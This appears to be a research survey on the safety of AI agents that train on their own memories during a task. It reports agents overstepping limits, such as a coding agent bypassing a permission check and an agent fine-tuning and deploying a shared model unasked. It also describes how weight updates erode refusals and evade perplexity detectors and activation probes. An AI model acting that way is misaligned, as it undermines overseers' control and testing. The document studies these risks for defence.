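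Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data are ordinary instructions. Luxi He and colleagues found in 2024 that the damage depends on which harmless examples are used. Those that resemble harmful examples in the model's representations or gradients can do substantial damage, as the inner product would suggest. Both groups studied separate fine-tuning jobs rather than a few weight updates during a task.

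### Mistakes and habits that enter the weights

An agent can also learn something dangerous while still refusing every request it refused before. TMEM's prompt asks for answers that the session directly supports, but an answer based on a wrong search result also meets that requirement. Once the agent has trained on the resulting pair, the history is gone, so it can't check the answer against it. The changed model then generates the next pairs, which may repeat the mistake.

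False memories of permission are an obvious danger. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, EAL-Bench, that links such memories to unauthorised actions. Even a true memory of permission can spread too far. In an invented example, an agent has a 10 percent chance of answering "yes" when it asks itself whether it may delete a folder. Its user then allows it to delete one particular folder, and training raises the chance of "yes" for that folder to 69 percent. If half of that increase, measured in log-odds, carries over to a second folder, the chance of "yes" for the second folder rises from 10 to 33 percent. The agent is still cautious about most things, but it is now more likely to conclude that it may delete a folder its user never gave it permission to delete.

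The survey also describes a coding agent that gets around a permission check to finish a repair, receives a high score and stores the workaround as a reusable skill. The agent can then use the skill in later tasks, without the circumstances that produced it. TMEM prompts the model to write down lessons as well as facts, so this kind of lesson could enter its adapter. It would last only until the end of the episode, but one episode can contain several unrelated questions. Ding and colleagues describe a system, PEAM, that gives each category of task its own adapter. That should keep a coding habit out of the agent's emails, as long as the system chooses the right category.

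*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that safety alignment can decline in self-evolving agents as they accumulate memory, and that these agents can introduce security holes when they create and reuse tools. Such problems appeared even in agents built on leading models like Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent built on Gemini can't run gradient steps on the model's weights during a task, so this kind of risk doesn't require weight updates. Similarly, in the Apple study of replay and training, replayed text, rather than training, led agents to stop testing their answers. There is no good evidence yet on whether the same experience does more harm in the weights than in the prompt.

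### What a few steps do to refusals

The most useful experiment on this question is in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* by Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *In-Place Test-Time Training*. Their adapter learns from the user's messages during a conversation and is discarded at the end. They ran 100 hostile sessions on each of four open models, with and without updates, and harmful compliance was 13 percentage points higher on average with updates.

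They then kept the sessions unchanged and trained the adapter on other text. The table gives the percentage of final harmful requests that the models complied with, averaged over the four models.

| Update text | First answer | At least one of ten further answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 43.8 |
| The hostile user's own messages | 47.3 | 66.0 |
| Harmful text on another subject | 34.5 | 48.3 |
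| Harmless text on the same subject | 33.8 | 43.5 |
| Unrelated harmless instructions | 31.8 | 43.5 |

According to the paper, replacing the text removes most of the increase. On average, harmless text leaves no increase, but individual models vary. With harmless text on the same subject, Llama-3.1-8B complied at least once in ten tries with 30 percent of the requests, up from 20 percent, while Qwen3-8B and Gemma complied slightly less often than before. With only 100 requests per model, these differences may be due to chance.

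This is fairly reassuring about accidental damage, at least for an adapter trained for at most eleven steps on questions without answers. It doesn't rule out damage from longer training or damage to restraints other than refusal.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, studied updates that the system discards after every answer. Training only on the request itself raised the share of harmful requests that models answered at least once in ten tries from 4 to 17 percent on average. They conclude that training itself is enough to erode safety. But the requests were harmful, so the training text wasn't neutral, and Feng's results with harmless text suggest otherwise. The effect also varied with the model and the number of training steps. Qwen3-8B went from 0 to 16 percent after one step and was back at 2 percent after five, while Qwen3-32B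 never rose above its starting level of 2 percent. Under deliberate misuse the average reached 95 percent, so discarding the update after an answer doesn't protect that answer.

It is unclear how far this carries over to a rank-6 adapter that lasts for one episode. Feng's adapters had rank 16 and covered every linear layer. In Qwen3-8B, that means training about 44 million weights, compared with about 0.7 million for TMEM's adapter. TMEM's adapter also changes only the last four layers, which leaves less room for damage. On the other hand, TMEM takes about thirty steps in a LoCoMo conversation and trains on answers as well as questions, while aTTT takes up to about twenty steps in a household task. A refusal can depend on the first few words of a reply, so a small change to the weights might be enough to remove it.

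Ren and colleagues report no test of refusals, or of general ability on unrelated tasks, after an update in the main text of their TMEM paper. Wang and colleagues tested aTTT on household tasks and software bugs, and report no such test either. They did vary the adapter's size with Qwen3.5-27B. The success rate stayed within 1.4 points of the rate without training at ranks 4 to 16, but fell 4.3 points below it at rank 32, a difference of six games out of 140. This suggests that larger adapters can do more harm, at least on the tasks the agent was training on.

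TMEM's reinforcement learning stage raises a separate problem. It permanently changes the base weights and rewards only the final answer, so if it made the model refuse less, resetting the run-time updates would not undo that. But this stage happens before release, when the developer can still test the model as usual.

### Screening the update text

The simplest protection is to check text before the agent trains on it. Feng's team ran Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on each user message and ended the session at the first message it labelled unsafe. Qwen3Guard flagged all 100 hostile sessions before the final request.

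The first flag came at message 6.56 on average, after the adapter had trained on five or six messages. Ending the session removes those updates too, whereas skipping only the flagged message would keep them. The study doesn't test skipping.

The screening result also lacks a false-alarm rate. If a screen wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless messages (an invented figure), it would end about 10 percent of harmless sessions within eleven messages. The hostile sessions were also fixed in advance, so nobody had adapted them to get past the screen. However, in two other sets of hostile sessions, whose earlier messages were less openly harmful, updates did not consistently increase compliance. Text that a screen is more likely to miss may therefore also be less damaging to train on.

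In TMEM, the screen would have to cover the question-answer pairs, which the model writes itself. A classifier for harmful content would let "The client accepts Friday meetings" through, because the sentence is false but otherwise harmless. Catching such errors requires comparing each pair with the passage it came from before the software deletes the history. Gong and colleagues mention a system called MemTX that separates writing a memory from accepting it as true and records where it came from. Doing the same for update text would make sense, but it would slow down each write and wouldn't help when the source itself was wrong.

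### Looking for damage in the updated model

A provider could also inspect the model after each update. Antonelli and colleagues proposed a detector that keeps a private set of harmful requests with compliant answers. If an update makes those answers less surprising to the model, something has probably gone wrong. The detector calculates

$$d = \frac{\overline{D}}{S_D}$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average fall in perplexity over the set and $S_D$ is the standard deviation of the falls. It raises an alarm when $d$ exceeds a threshold. In their own tests it caught the basic forms of misuse with few false alarms, though they doubted that it would withstand attackers who adapted to it.

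Feng's team applied the detector to Qwen3-8B with the published threshold of 0.770. It flagged none of the 100 hostile sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. Recalibrating the threshold didn't help. When the team checked each update instead of the whole session, the published threshold flagged 80 percent of hostile sessions and 81 percent of harmless ones, so its flags were useless as a warning.

The formula for $d$ may explain this. If an update makes the model more compliant on only one of the 100 reference requests, $d$ is 0.1 however large the change is, because the average change and the standard deviation grow in proportion. If every affected request shifted toward compliance by the same amount, at least 38 of the 100 would have to shift before $d$ passed 0.770. The damage in Feng's sessions was narrow. Without the conversation in its context, the updated model complied with its own session's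 final request in 8 percent of cases and with other sessions' final requests in 2.1 percent, compared with 1 percent before any update.

Simpler ways of limiting drift, such as aTTT's weighting of repeated text, have the same problem. Wang's team measured drift on household tasks, and a model could drift only slightly on average there but still change greatly in how it responds to one kind of harmful request.

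### Giving refusals a place in the loss

Since the loss ignores refusals, one remedy is to add them:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{safety}}$$

Here $L_{\text{safety}}$ is the loss on stored examples of good refusals and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. This method, called safety replay, would add little computation to TMEM. TMEM's batches hold 16 examples, so a write with twelve pairs could include four refusals and still take five steps.

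Another option is to keep the examples out of the training text and use them to correct the direction of the update. A-GEM, an established method from continual learning, does this. Let $u$ be the proposed update and $s$ the direction that makes the stored examples more likely. If the two conflict, meaning that $u \cdot s$ is negative, the method uses

$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\, s$$

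With $u = (-1, 2)$ and $s = (1, 0)$, the corrected update is $(0, 2)$. It keeps the part that doesn't affect the refusals and drops the part that weakens them. This protection holds only for small steps and only for the stored examples on average, so the update can still weaken a refusal that resembles none of them.

There is little evidence for either method in a running agent. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) tested stored examples with small image classifiers. Keeping up to 15,000 old images helped a lot when the classifier had to tell all the digits apart, but made little difference in an easier version of the test. The paper used the images to decide which updates to allow, rather than mixing them into the training data.

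Gong's survey lists several methods for preserving a language model's safety during fine-tuning, including Safe LoRA, SafeGrad and SafeMERGE. It does not settle whether their protection lasts through a long series of different updates, as an agent would need. Nobody seems to have tested safety replay within an agent's episode.

### Updates with a guarantee

The main purpose of the work by Elmecker-Plakolm's team was to find limits that come with a proof. They call an update procedure $\mathcal{M}$ $\delta$-safe if, for every possible training set $\mathcal{D}'$,

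$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\left(\theta + \mathcal{M}(\theta, \mathcal{D}'),\, x,\, y\right)\right] \leq \delta$$

The function $\phi$ scores the model's failure on an input $x$ whose correct response is $y$. For refusals, it could be 1 when the model complies with a harmful request and 0 when it refuses. The guarantee is then that the average failure rate stays at or below $\delta$ whatever text the agent trains on, even if an attacker wrote it.

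The method gives each weight an interval around its released value, chosen so that the model meets the requirement for every combination of weights within the intervals. When training pushes a weight outside its interval, the software moves it back to the nearest edge.

For example, suppose a tiny model has two weights, 1 and 0.5, and refuses a certain request as long as their sum is positive. If each weight may move by at most 0.7, the sum can't fall below 0.1, so the model always refuses. If training would lower the first weight by 2, the software limits the drop to 0.7.

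In a real network, the method has to calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each layer can produce. It assumes the worst case at every point, even when those cases can't occur together. The guarantee remains valid, but the intervals become tighter than necessary. The problem gets worse in deeper and wider networks, where the early layers may end up practically frozen.

The guarantee also has to allow for the limited number of test examples. If the worst-case failure rate on $N$ held-out requests is $\hat\phi$, the true worst case is, with confidence $1-\beta$, at most

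$$\hat\phi + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With a measured 2 percent on 1,000 requests and 99 percent confidence, the bound is 6.8 percent. With 10,000 requests it is 3.5 percent.

The bound holds for any training text, but it assumes that the held-out requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but hostile users look for requests that the sample doesn't contain. A model could satisfy the bound and still comply with every request of some rare kind, because the bound covers only an average over requests like those in the sample.

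The experiments were also much simpler than updating a chat model. On text, the team classified hate speech and sentiment, and updated only a single linear layer on top of frozen language models. A refusal is a whole generated reply, which is much harder to bound than the output of one layer. TMEM would be a comparatively easy case, because its updates affect only the last four layers and leave $A$ fixed, which makes the correction $BA$ a linear function of the trained weights. But those layers still contain attention, and the activation function in Qwen3's feed-forward blocks falls slightly before it rises, which the basic method can't handle.

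Safe intervals can also leave too little room to learn. In one digit test, the classifier reached only 20 percent accuracy on its second task. Freezing a few weights that mattered most for the first task raised this to 39 percent, and shaping the intervals with sample data from the second task raised it to 73 percent. An agent has its update text before it trains, so it could do something similar, but it would have to compute new intervals at each write. This separate optimisation could easily take longer than five gradient steps.

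### A guard that learns instead

A different approach keeps the acting model's weights fixed and lets the safeguards learn. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts two safeguards around a frozen DeepSeek model. One is a set of written rules, memories, skills and permissions, which the system revises after every task. The other is a guard, a separate four-billion-parameter model that judges whether an action is safe. Its weights change only occasionally, through reinforcement learning on its past verdicts. The reward penalises a missed danger more heavily than a false alarm, and a KL penalty keeps the guard close to its original version.

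The system worked through 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, so it could learn only from earlier ones. The results are in percent.

| Safeguards | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 22.7 |
| Fixed guard | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| Fixed rules and guard | 28.4 | 43.8 |
| Learning rules, fixed guard | 18.0 | 75.2 |
| Learning rules and guard | 14.0 | 76.1 |

Most of the improvement over fixed safeguards comes from the written rules. On 300 new tasks, the system had unsafe outcomes in 7.67 percent of cases whether or not the guard had trained on the first 512 tasks. After the guard had trained on all 1,024, the rate fell to 5.67 percent, or six fewer unsafe outcomes. Training also made the guard slightly more likely to flag cases as unsafe. On a separate benchmark, it caught 75.5 percent of unsafe cases, up from 72.8, but correctly cleared 88.4 percent of safe ones, down from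 89.6.

The system learned from the benchmarks' official labels of whether each outcome was safe. In ordinary use, someone would have to supply those labels, and wrong ones would train the safeguards incorrectly, giving them the same problem of false memories as the agent.

An external guard has one clear advantage for an agent like TMEM: updates to the agent's adapter can't change the guard's weights. But Cheng and colleagues kept the acting model frozen throughout, so it is unknown whether the guard would work as well for an agent that updates itself. A guard that has learned how one model tends to fail may be less reliable when that model changes every few thousand tokens.

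## Can an agent that changes while it works still be tested and overseen?

Before developers release a model, they test, for example, how often it refuses harmful requests and whether it obeys instructions an attacker has planted in a web page. The results describe the model with its base weights $\theta_0$. After its first memory write, however, TMEM acts with weights $\theta_0 + \Delta_t$, where $\Delta_t$ depends on what the agent has read and done since the episode began.

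To apply a test result for $\theta_0$ to the acting model, a developer also needs either a bound or evidence about the update process. A bound is a proof that no update the software permits can change the tested behaviour by more than a known amount. The guarantees by Elmecker-Plakolm's team are of this kind, but so far they cover only small classifiers. Evidence about the update process would come from running many complete episodes, including memory writes, and measuring what the changed models did. Without either, the tests are evidence only about the model as it was before the first memory write.

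Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They say current safety methods certify "snapshots" of a system's behaviour, but safety also depends on what the system becomes after its updates. They are mainly concerned with agents that can rewrite their own learning rules. TMEM's agent is much easier to test because it can't do this and only supplies text to a fixed training procedure.

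*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a system that has changed. It warns that successful adaptation is no evidence that the system is still safe. For example, TMEM's better scores on LongMemEval-S are no reason to expect that it still refuses the requests it refused before.

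### Testing the process

Suppose a service runs 100,000 episodes a day with ten memory writes each (invented figures). That makes a million sets of weights a day, each controlling one agent for a short time. Nobody can run a full test suite on all of them. A tester can instead sample episodes, run them from start to finish with updates switched on, and count the failures.

If 3,000 sampled episodes contain no failure, the true failure rate is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound comes from a rule of thumb, which is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. At 100,000 episodes a day, that rate could still mean up to about 100 failures a day. Showing that there is less than one a day would take about 300,000 clean episodes.

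The same arithmetic applies to a frozen agent, but a frozen agent is easier to test. To find out how it behaves at step 60, a tester can write a plausible history and start the agent from there. With TMEM, the tester also needs the adapter that history would have produced, so the earlier memory writes have to run first. Testers should also break down the results by number of writes, because an average can hide a failure that appears only after the eighth write.

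*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) presents a method of this kind for ordinary models. The developer simulates a new model's deployment on a representative sample of production conversations, predicts how often the model will misbehave, and repeats the measurement after release to check the prediction. For an agent that updates itself, the simulation would have to include the memory writes and tools that respond to its actions. The paper also recommends traditional tests for rare and severe failures, since a random sample of ordinary users contains few attackers.

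Testers also have to decide what to compare the updated model with. *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for self-driving planners (the software that chooses a car's path) that keep learning from new driving logs after release. Backward transfer, a common measure in continual learning, is a model's final score on a task minus its score just after learning that task. If a planner scores 80 at release, 70 just after an update and 70 at the end (again invented numbers), backward transfer is zero even though the planner has lost ten points. In the benchmark, too, the average loss was already present when the planner had just finished learning, so backward transfer didn't detect it.

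The result also depended on the type of test. When the researchers compared planned paths with recorded ones, the updated version of one planner beat the released version in half of the runs. When the planner drove in simulation and had to deal with the results of its own decisions, the updated version did worse on every score. So a tester should compare TMEM's changed models with $\theta_0$ both by asking them questions and by letting them act. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continual training of a large language model, also compares the result with the starting checkpoint and concludes that this comparison requires a broad range of benchmarks.

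### Is text memory any different?

A sceptic could reply that text memory also changes behaviour after testing. A frozen model can receive far more contexts than any test suite contains, and a single line of text can do lasting harm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent improves another. Some tasks in a poisoned benchmark used self-signed security certificates, and the improving agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Without any weight update, later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark.

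Frozen weights don't make an agent fully tested, but with text memory the model itself stays constant, and the overseer can see the text it is reading when it acts. The software can label passages that come from web pages, and the developer can train the model to distrust instructions in them. If the agent instead updates its weights on a lesson from a web page, the lesson no longer carries a label, and the model can't tell it apart from what the developer taught it.

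A second reply is that resetting the adapter after each episode confines any damage to that episode, although, as the example of the copied invoices showed, a reset can't undo what the agent has already done. Resets also help testers, because every episode starts from the same weights. A sample from January is still informative in June if the tasks and software are similar. If the adapter carries over, as in *RPMem*, a user's 64th session depends on the 63 before it, and the tester has to simulate months of use.

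Finally, frozen agents also fail when the world changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that an agent should never stop learning if its environment is too complex to master in advance and it still receives a reward signal after release. The world may change for outside reasons or because of the agent's own actions, as when a recommendation system shapes its users' tastes. The owner's goals may also change, and some situations will be new to the agent. They exempt problems that a program has completely solved, such as checkers.

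One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. It learns from whether users accept its suggestions, and a new version comes out every 1.5 to 2 hours. This training cut the number of suggestions by 21 percent and raised the acceptance rate by 28 percent. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders has updated itself from the outcomes of its matches since 2021, and it adds over $30 million in revenue a year. Lyft's team admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the global launch, they ran extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and the new algorithm in the same market.

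Both companies update one central system that serves everybody. Cursor produces 12 to 16 versions a day, few enough to compare each with its predecessor. The hypothetical TMEM service would produce a million a day, each for a single episode. The examples therefore support frequent central updates more than updates within an episode. A frozen model can also learn about many changes, such as this year's expense rules, from text. But the objection is right that freezing a model is not safe by default, since an agent that keeps applying last year's rules is also failing.

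### Reading the lessons and tracing an action

People can read text memory, but that doesn't mean anyone has. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96 percent of which the system had created without the user asking.

TMEM's question-answer pairs exist as text before the training step, so the software can save them. Ding and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about TMEM when they write that updates like these leave no audit trail for where a change in the weights came from. With twenty pairs and a thousand tokens per write, as in the market example, the log of an episode with ten writes would hold about 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes. At 100,000 episodes a day, the logs would take up about four gigabytes a day, which costs almost nothing to store. But they would also contain 20 million pairs a day, so people could read only a sample, and software would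 have to search the rest.

The log also omits the passage each pair came from, because TMEM deletes the history, so an overseer reading the log sees no difference between a false pair and a true one. Anything the agent chose not to write down is missing too, such as a condition attached to a permission. The log also doesn't show how training changed the model. After a few small gradient steps, the model may not have learned a pair at all, or it may have changed its answers to related questions too, as in the weekday example. Because the log only records what the agent tried to learn, the overseer has to test the changed model to find out the result.

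The next task is to find which lesson caused a bad action. With text memory, an investigator can remove one note from the context, rerun the step several times and see whether the action changes. With weights, the investigator can rerun the step with adapters saved after earlier writes. If the behaviour changed at just one of ten writes, a binary search can find that write by testing at most four of the saved adapters. However, an earlier adapter also lacks the facts from later writes and may fail at the step for that reason.

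TMEM's simple training rule offers another way. $B$ starts at zero, and plain gradient descent only ever adds to it. If the loss averages over the pairs in a batch, the adapter at any later point is

$$B = -\eta \sum_s \frac{1}{n_s} \sum_i g_{i,s}$$

where $s$ counts the gradient steps, $n_s$ is the number of pairs in the batch at step $s$, and $g_{i,s}$ is the gradient for pair $i$. Each pair thus has its own terms in the sum. An investigator could compute these terms and check which pairs pushed the model most strongly towards the bad action, using the inner product of gradients described earlier. This would be an approximation, because each pair also influenced the gradients of later ones. Ren and colleagues don't report trying anything like it.

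### Deleting a fact and undoing an update

According to Ding and colleagues, parametric memory has "no tombstone", so nobody can mark a single fact in a weight matrix as deleted, as they could with a row in a database. The researchers found no parametric memory method that can undo one update without replaying the training.

For a small adapter, however, replaying the training is feasible. The software sets $B$ to zero and repeats the training from the saved log without the unwanted pair. With ten writes of twenty pairs each, this takes about 100 gradient steps. The log must preserve the training order, which affects the result. The software must also search for any later pairs that repeat the fact, since the model had already learned it when it wrote them. O'Neill's experiments showed that it isn't enough to check that the model no longer answers the question.

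Deleting text can take just as much work, because copies may survive elsewhere. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly forgotten information came back in response to indirect questions. One proposed remedy withdraws everything derived from the deleted source and restores only what passes a new check. This requires a record of what was derived from what, which summarising often destroys.

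Deletion also conflicts with keeping a log. If a client asks the service to forget that they refuse Fridays, the pair has to go from the log too, and from any saved adapter that trained on it. After that, nobody can exactly reproduce what the agent did. Ding and colleagues describe the same conflict for text memories with records that nobody can alter. (The law may settle which side gives way, a matter for the next section.)

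Weight-based memory does best at undoing a whole update. TMEM's adapter takes up about a megabyte, so saving a copy after each of a million daily writes would need roughly a terabyte of storage a day. Loading the copy saved before a bad write restores the earlier model exactly. It also removes all later writes, and the agent can relearn the useful facts from them only if the software has kept a log.

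Restoring an adapter doesn't undo what the agent did outside the computer, and it can lead the agent to repeat an action. For example, after a restore, the agent may write a slightly different payment request, which the bank treats as new and pays a second time. To prevent this, the software can record every irreversible action and return the recorded result instead of repeating the action. Text memories are little better, since only 27 of the 435 works in Ding's survey offer any form of rollback.

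An overseer may prefer to correct the agent and let it continue. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call an agent teachable if it can still take in corrections after any changes it is allowed to make to itself. They propose testing how strongly a small batch of corrections changes the updated model. Such a test would reveal the problem in the weekday example, where the outdated answer remained fairly likely after a correction. They also suggest reserving part of an adapter for future corrections, which in TMEM could mean keeping one of the six columns of $B$ out of ordinary writes. Their evidence so far is a small synthetic study in which a system remained competent while corrections lost their effect.

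### Reproducing an incident

To reproduce a frozen agent's action, an investigator needs the model version, the context, the settings and the random choices made when sampling. To reproduce the actions that follow, the investigator also needs the recorded tool results. If the agent has fast weights, the investigator also needs the adapter weights as they were at the moment of the action.

A log of the training pairs is only a partial substitute for the saved adapter. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. Repeating the training then produces a slightly different adapter. If the agent was nearly undecided between two actions, it may now choose the other one, and the rest of the episode will differ from the original. A provider that expects to investigate incidents should therefore save the adapters as well as the text,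 at least for a few weeks.

### Monitors made for the original model

Some providers monitor a model's internal activations as well as its output. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ of the activations $x$ and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. Developers fit the weights $w$ to one model, so the probe may stop working if an update to the model shifts its activations.

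Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two models with about two and seven billion weights, then updated the models without refitting the probes. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random dangerous example a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe). After training with rank-16 LoRA adapters, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of cases. In 13.75 percent it ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Storing the weights at lower precision, another common change, reduced AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1 to 3 percent of cases.

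*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. Probes for harmful requests, fitted to four base models, lost at most 0.015 in AUC on the models' successors, which had undergone far more training than a LoRA adapter gets. The probes kept working even though the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe measures only movement along its own direction $w$, so a turn of 30 degrees should leave it with about 87 percent ($\cos 30°$) of the separation between the two groups, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

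The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Tsatsos used a set of requests called XSTest, and Duan's refusal probe, which used the same set, was the most robust of Duan's four probes. Duan's totals imply that it had a large drop in at most 12 percent of the cases that involved LoRA training, compared with at least 82 percent for the probe that detects personal data. A probe's robustness therefore depends heavily on what it detects, and an agent's memory is full of personal data.

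Duan also found that the information was usually still present in the updated model. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 stale probes, and this needs no labelled examples. A service that produces a million sets of weights a day would have to automate this realignment, and someone would have to check that it keeps working.

TMEM avoids part of the problem because it changes only the last four layers. For any given text, the activations in all earlier layers are identical to the base model's, so a probe there that detects harmful requests will work as well as it did before the update. But that probe can't detect what the changed layers do with the request. A probe for whether the model is about to comply would have to read the last layers, where the fast weights can interfere with it. Monitors that read only the text of requests and answers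 avoid this interference, but they can't detect anything the text doesn't reveal.

### When to test again, and who may start an update

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests monitoring after release as one way to catch a model that drifts into unsafe behaviour, though it notes that much depends on how continual learning works in practice. A stricter option is to test the model after each memory write and discard the update if the model fails. With 50 test prompts per write, the invented service would have to run 50 million test prompts a day. Testing one write in a thousand cuts this to 50,000, which is enough to notice that the process has gone wrong but protects almost none of the individual episodes.

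A strict test can also stop the agent from learning anything. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a study of robots and other agents that act in an environment, points out that rejecting every update keeps out all the harmful ones. It therefore recommends that developers also report how many useful updates pass and what resources the checks use. In TMEM, rejecting a write creates another problem, because the context is already full and the agent needs somewhere else to keep its history, such as a summary.

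*Towards Safe World Models* lists four possible responses to a failed test: stop learning, return to an earlier version, narrow what the system may do, or ask a person to review it. All of them need preparation. For example, an agent that has relied on its adapter for 60 steps can't simply continue without it.

The developer must also control changes to the update procedure itself. Test results for TMEM's process apply only to the memory-writing prompt, learning rate and adapter size used in the tests. Pu and colleagues warn that changing the mechanism behind future updates may invalidate earlier checks, so the developer should test again after changing the prompt, even if the base weights stay the same.

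An agent with enough access may also start training on its own initiative. The security company Irregular tested this in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026. One open model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application had to translate requests into an invented query language and got every held-out example wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training. The agent fine-tuned the shared model and deployed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself.

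The set-up made this likely, because the agent had access to the weights, training tools and the means to deploy a model, and training is a reasonable way to teach a model an unfamiliar language. Irregular found that agents were less likely to propose training when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models sometimes proposed training even when nothing in the task suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. In further experiments, agents' updates left sensitive information in the weights, which the model could later reproduce, and removed a refusal it had learned. Every service that used the shared model inherited these changes.

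Irregular concludes that an organisation should decide in advance whether an agent may modify the model, and should have any modified model tested and approved before it is deployed. The permission to train should be separate from the permission to deploy, because an agent with only one of them can't replace the model that others use. In Lu and Kankanhalli's *Agentic-TTT*, unlike in TMEM, the model decides when an update starts, so the software needs a permission check between that decision and the first gradient step.

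## How do laws and developers' safety policies treat a model that changes after release?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has explicit rules for AI that keeps learning after release. It treats AI systems, which are finished products with a purpose, separately from the general-purpose models, such as Qwen3, that companies build them on. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or sets the price of life insurance. An agent that organises a product launch probably isn't high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if a company uses it to screen applicants.

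### High-risk systems that keep learning

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy, data and human oversight. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. If another company makes such a modification, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

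Nobody could repeat such an assessment after every memory write, so Article 43 has an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, one of the Act's explanatory notes, the initial assessment must also have covered them.

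It is unclear how much the provider must determine in advance. TMEM's provider could specify the memory-writing prompt, the adapter's size and the learning rate, but not what the agent will learn. If specifying the procedure were enough, almost any self-updating system would qualify. But Article 43 also mentions changes in performance. These must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. On that reading, a provider would need evidence of how far memory writes can shift, for example, the ranking of older applicants. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

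One of CERRE's examples shows why limits on each system may not be enough. A hospital uses a program that estimates the risk of an operation, and the program's provider updates it under a plan agreed in advance. A second program uses the risk score to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. After the update, the second program's alarms may be less reliable, although nobody has changed that program. Agents that pass results to one another could have the same problem whenever one of them writes to its memory.

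Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. TMEM's self-training is a very short feedback loop. A recruiting agent that trained on a pair containing the claim that applicants with career breaks perform badly might repeat the claim in later pairs. aTTT's filter would slow this loop, but it wouldn't detect a bias that the agent expressed in new words each time.

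The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities are treated separately. Weight changes that happen through use may not count as design changes. If they don't, a recruiting agent that a private company started using in November 2027 could keep learning for years outside these rules.

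### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ operations (FLOP), the provider must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

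The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines estimate training compute as

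$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Qwen3-4B has about four billion weights, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. This gives roughly $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a third of which is $2.9 \times 10^{23}$.

Now take a TMEM episode with ten memory writes, each with a thousand tokens of question-answer pairs. With five passes over each set of pairs, the agent trains on 50,000 tokens:

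$$6 \times (4 \times 10^9) \times (5 \times 10^4) = 1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about 240 million times below the threshold. The actual compute is even lower, because TMEM computes gradients only for the last four layers. Training one adapter on a million tokens every day for a year would still use about 33,000 times less compute than the threshold.

If a company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Even the lower threshold equals the compute of about 28 million of these episodes.

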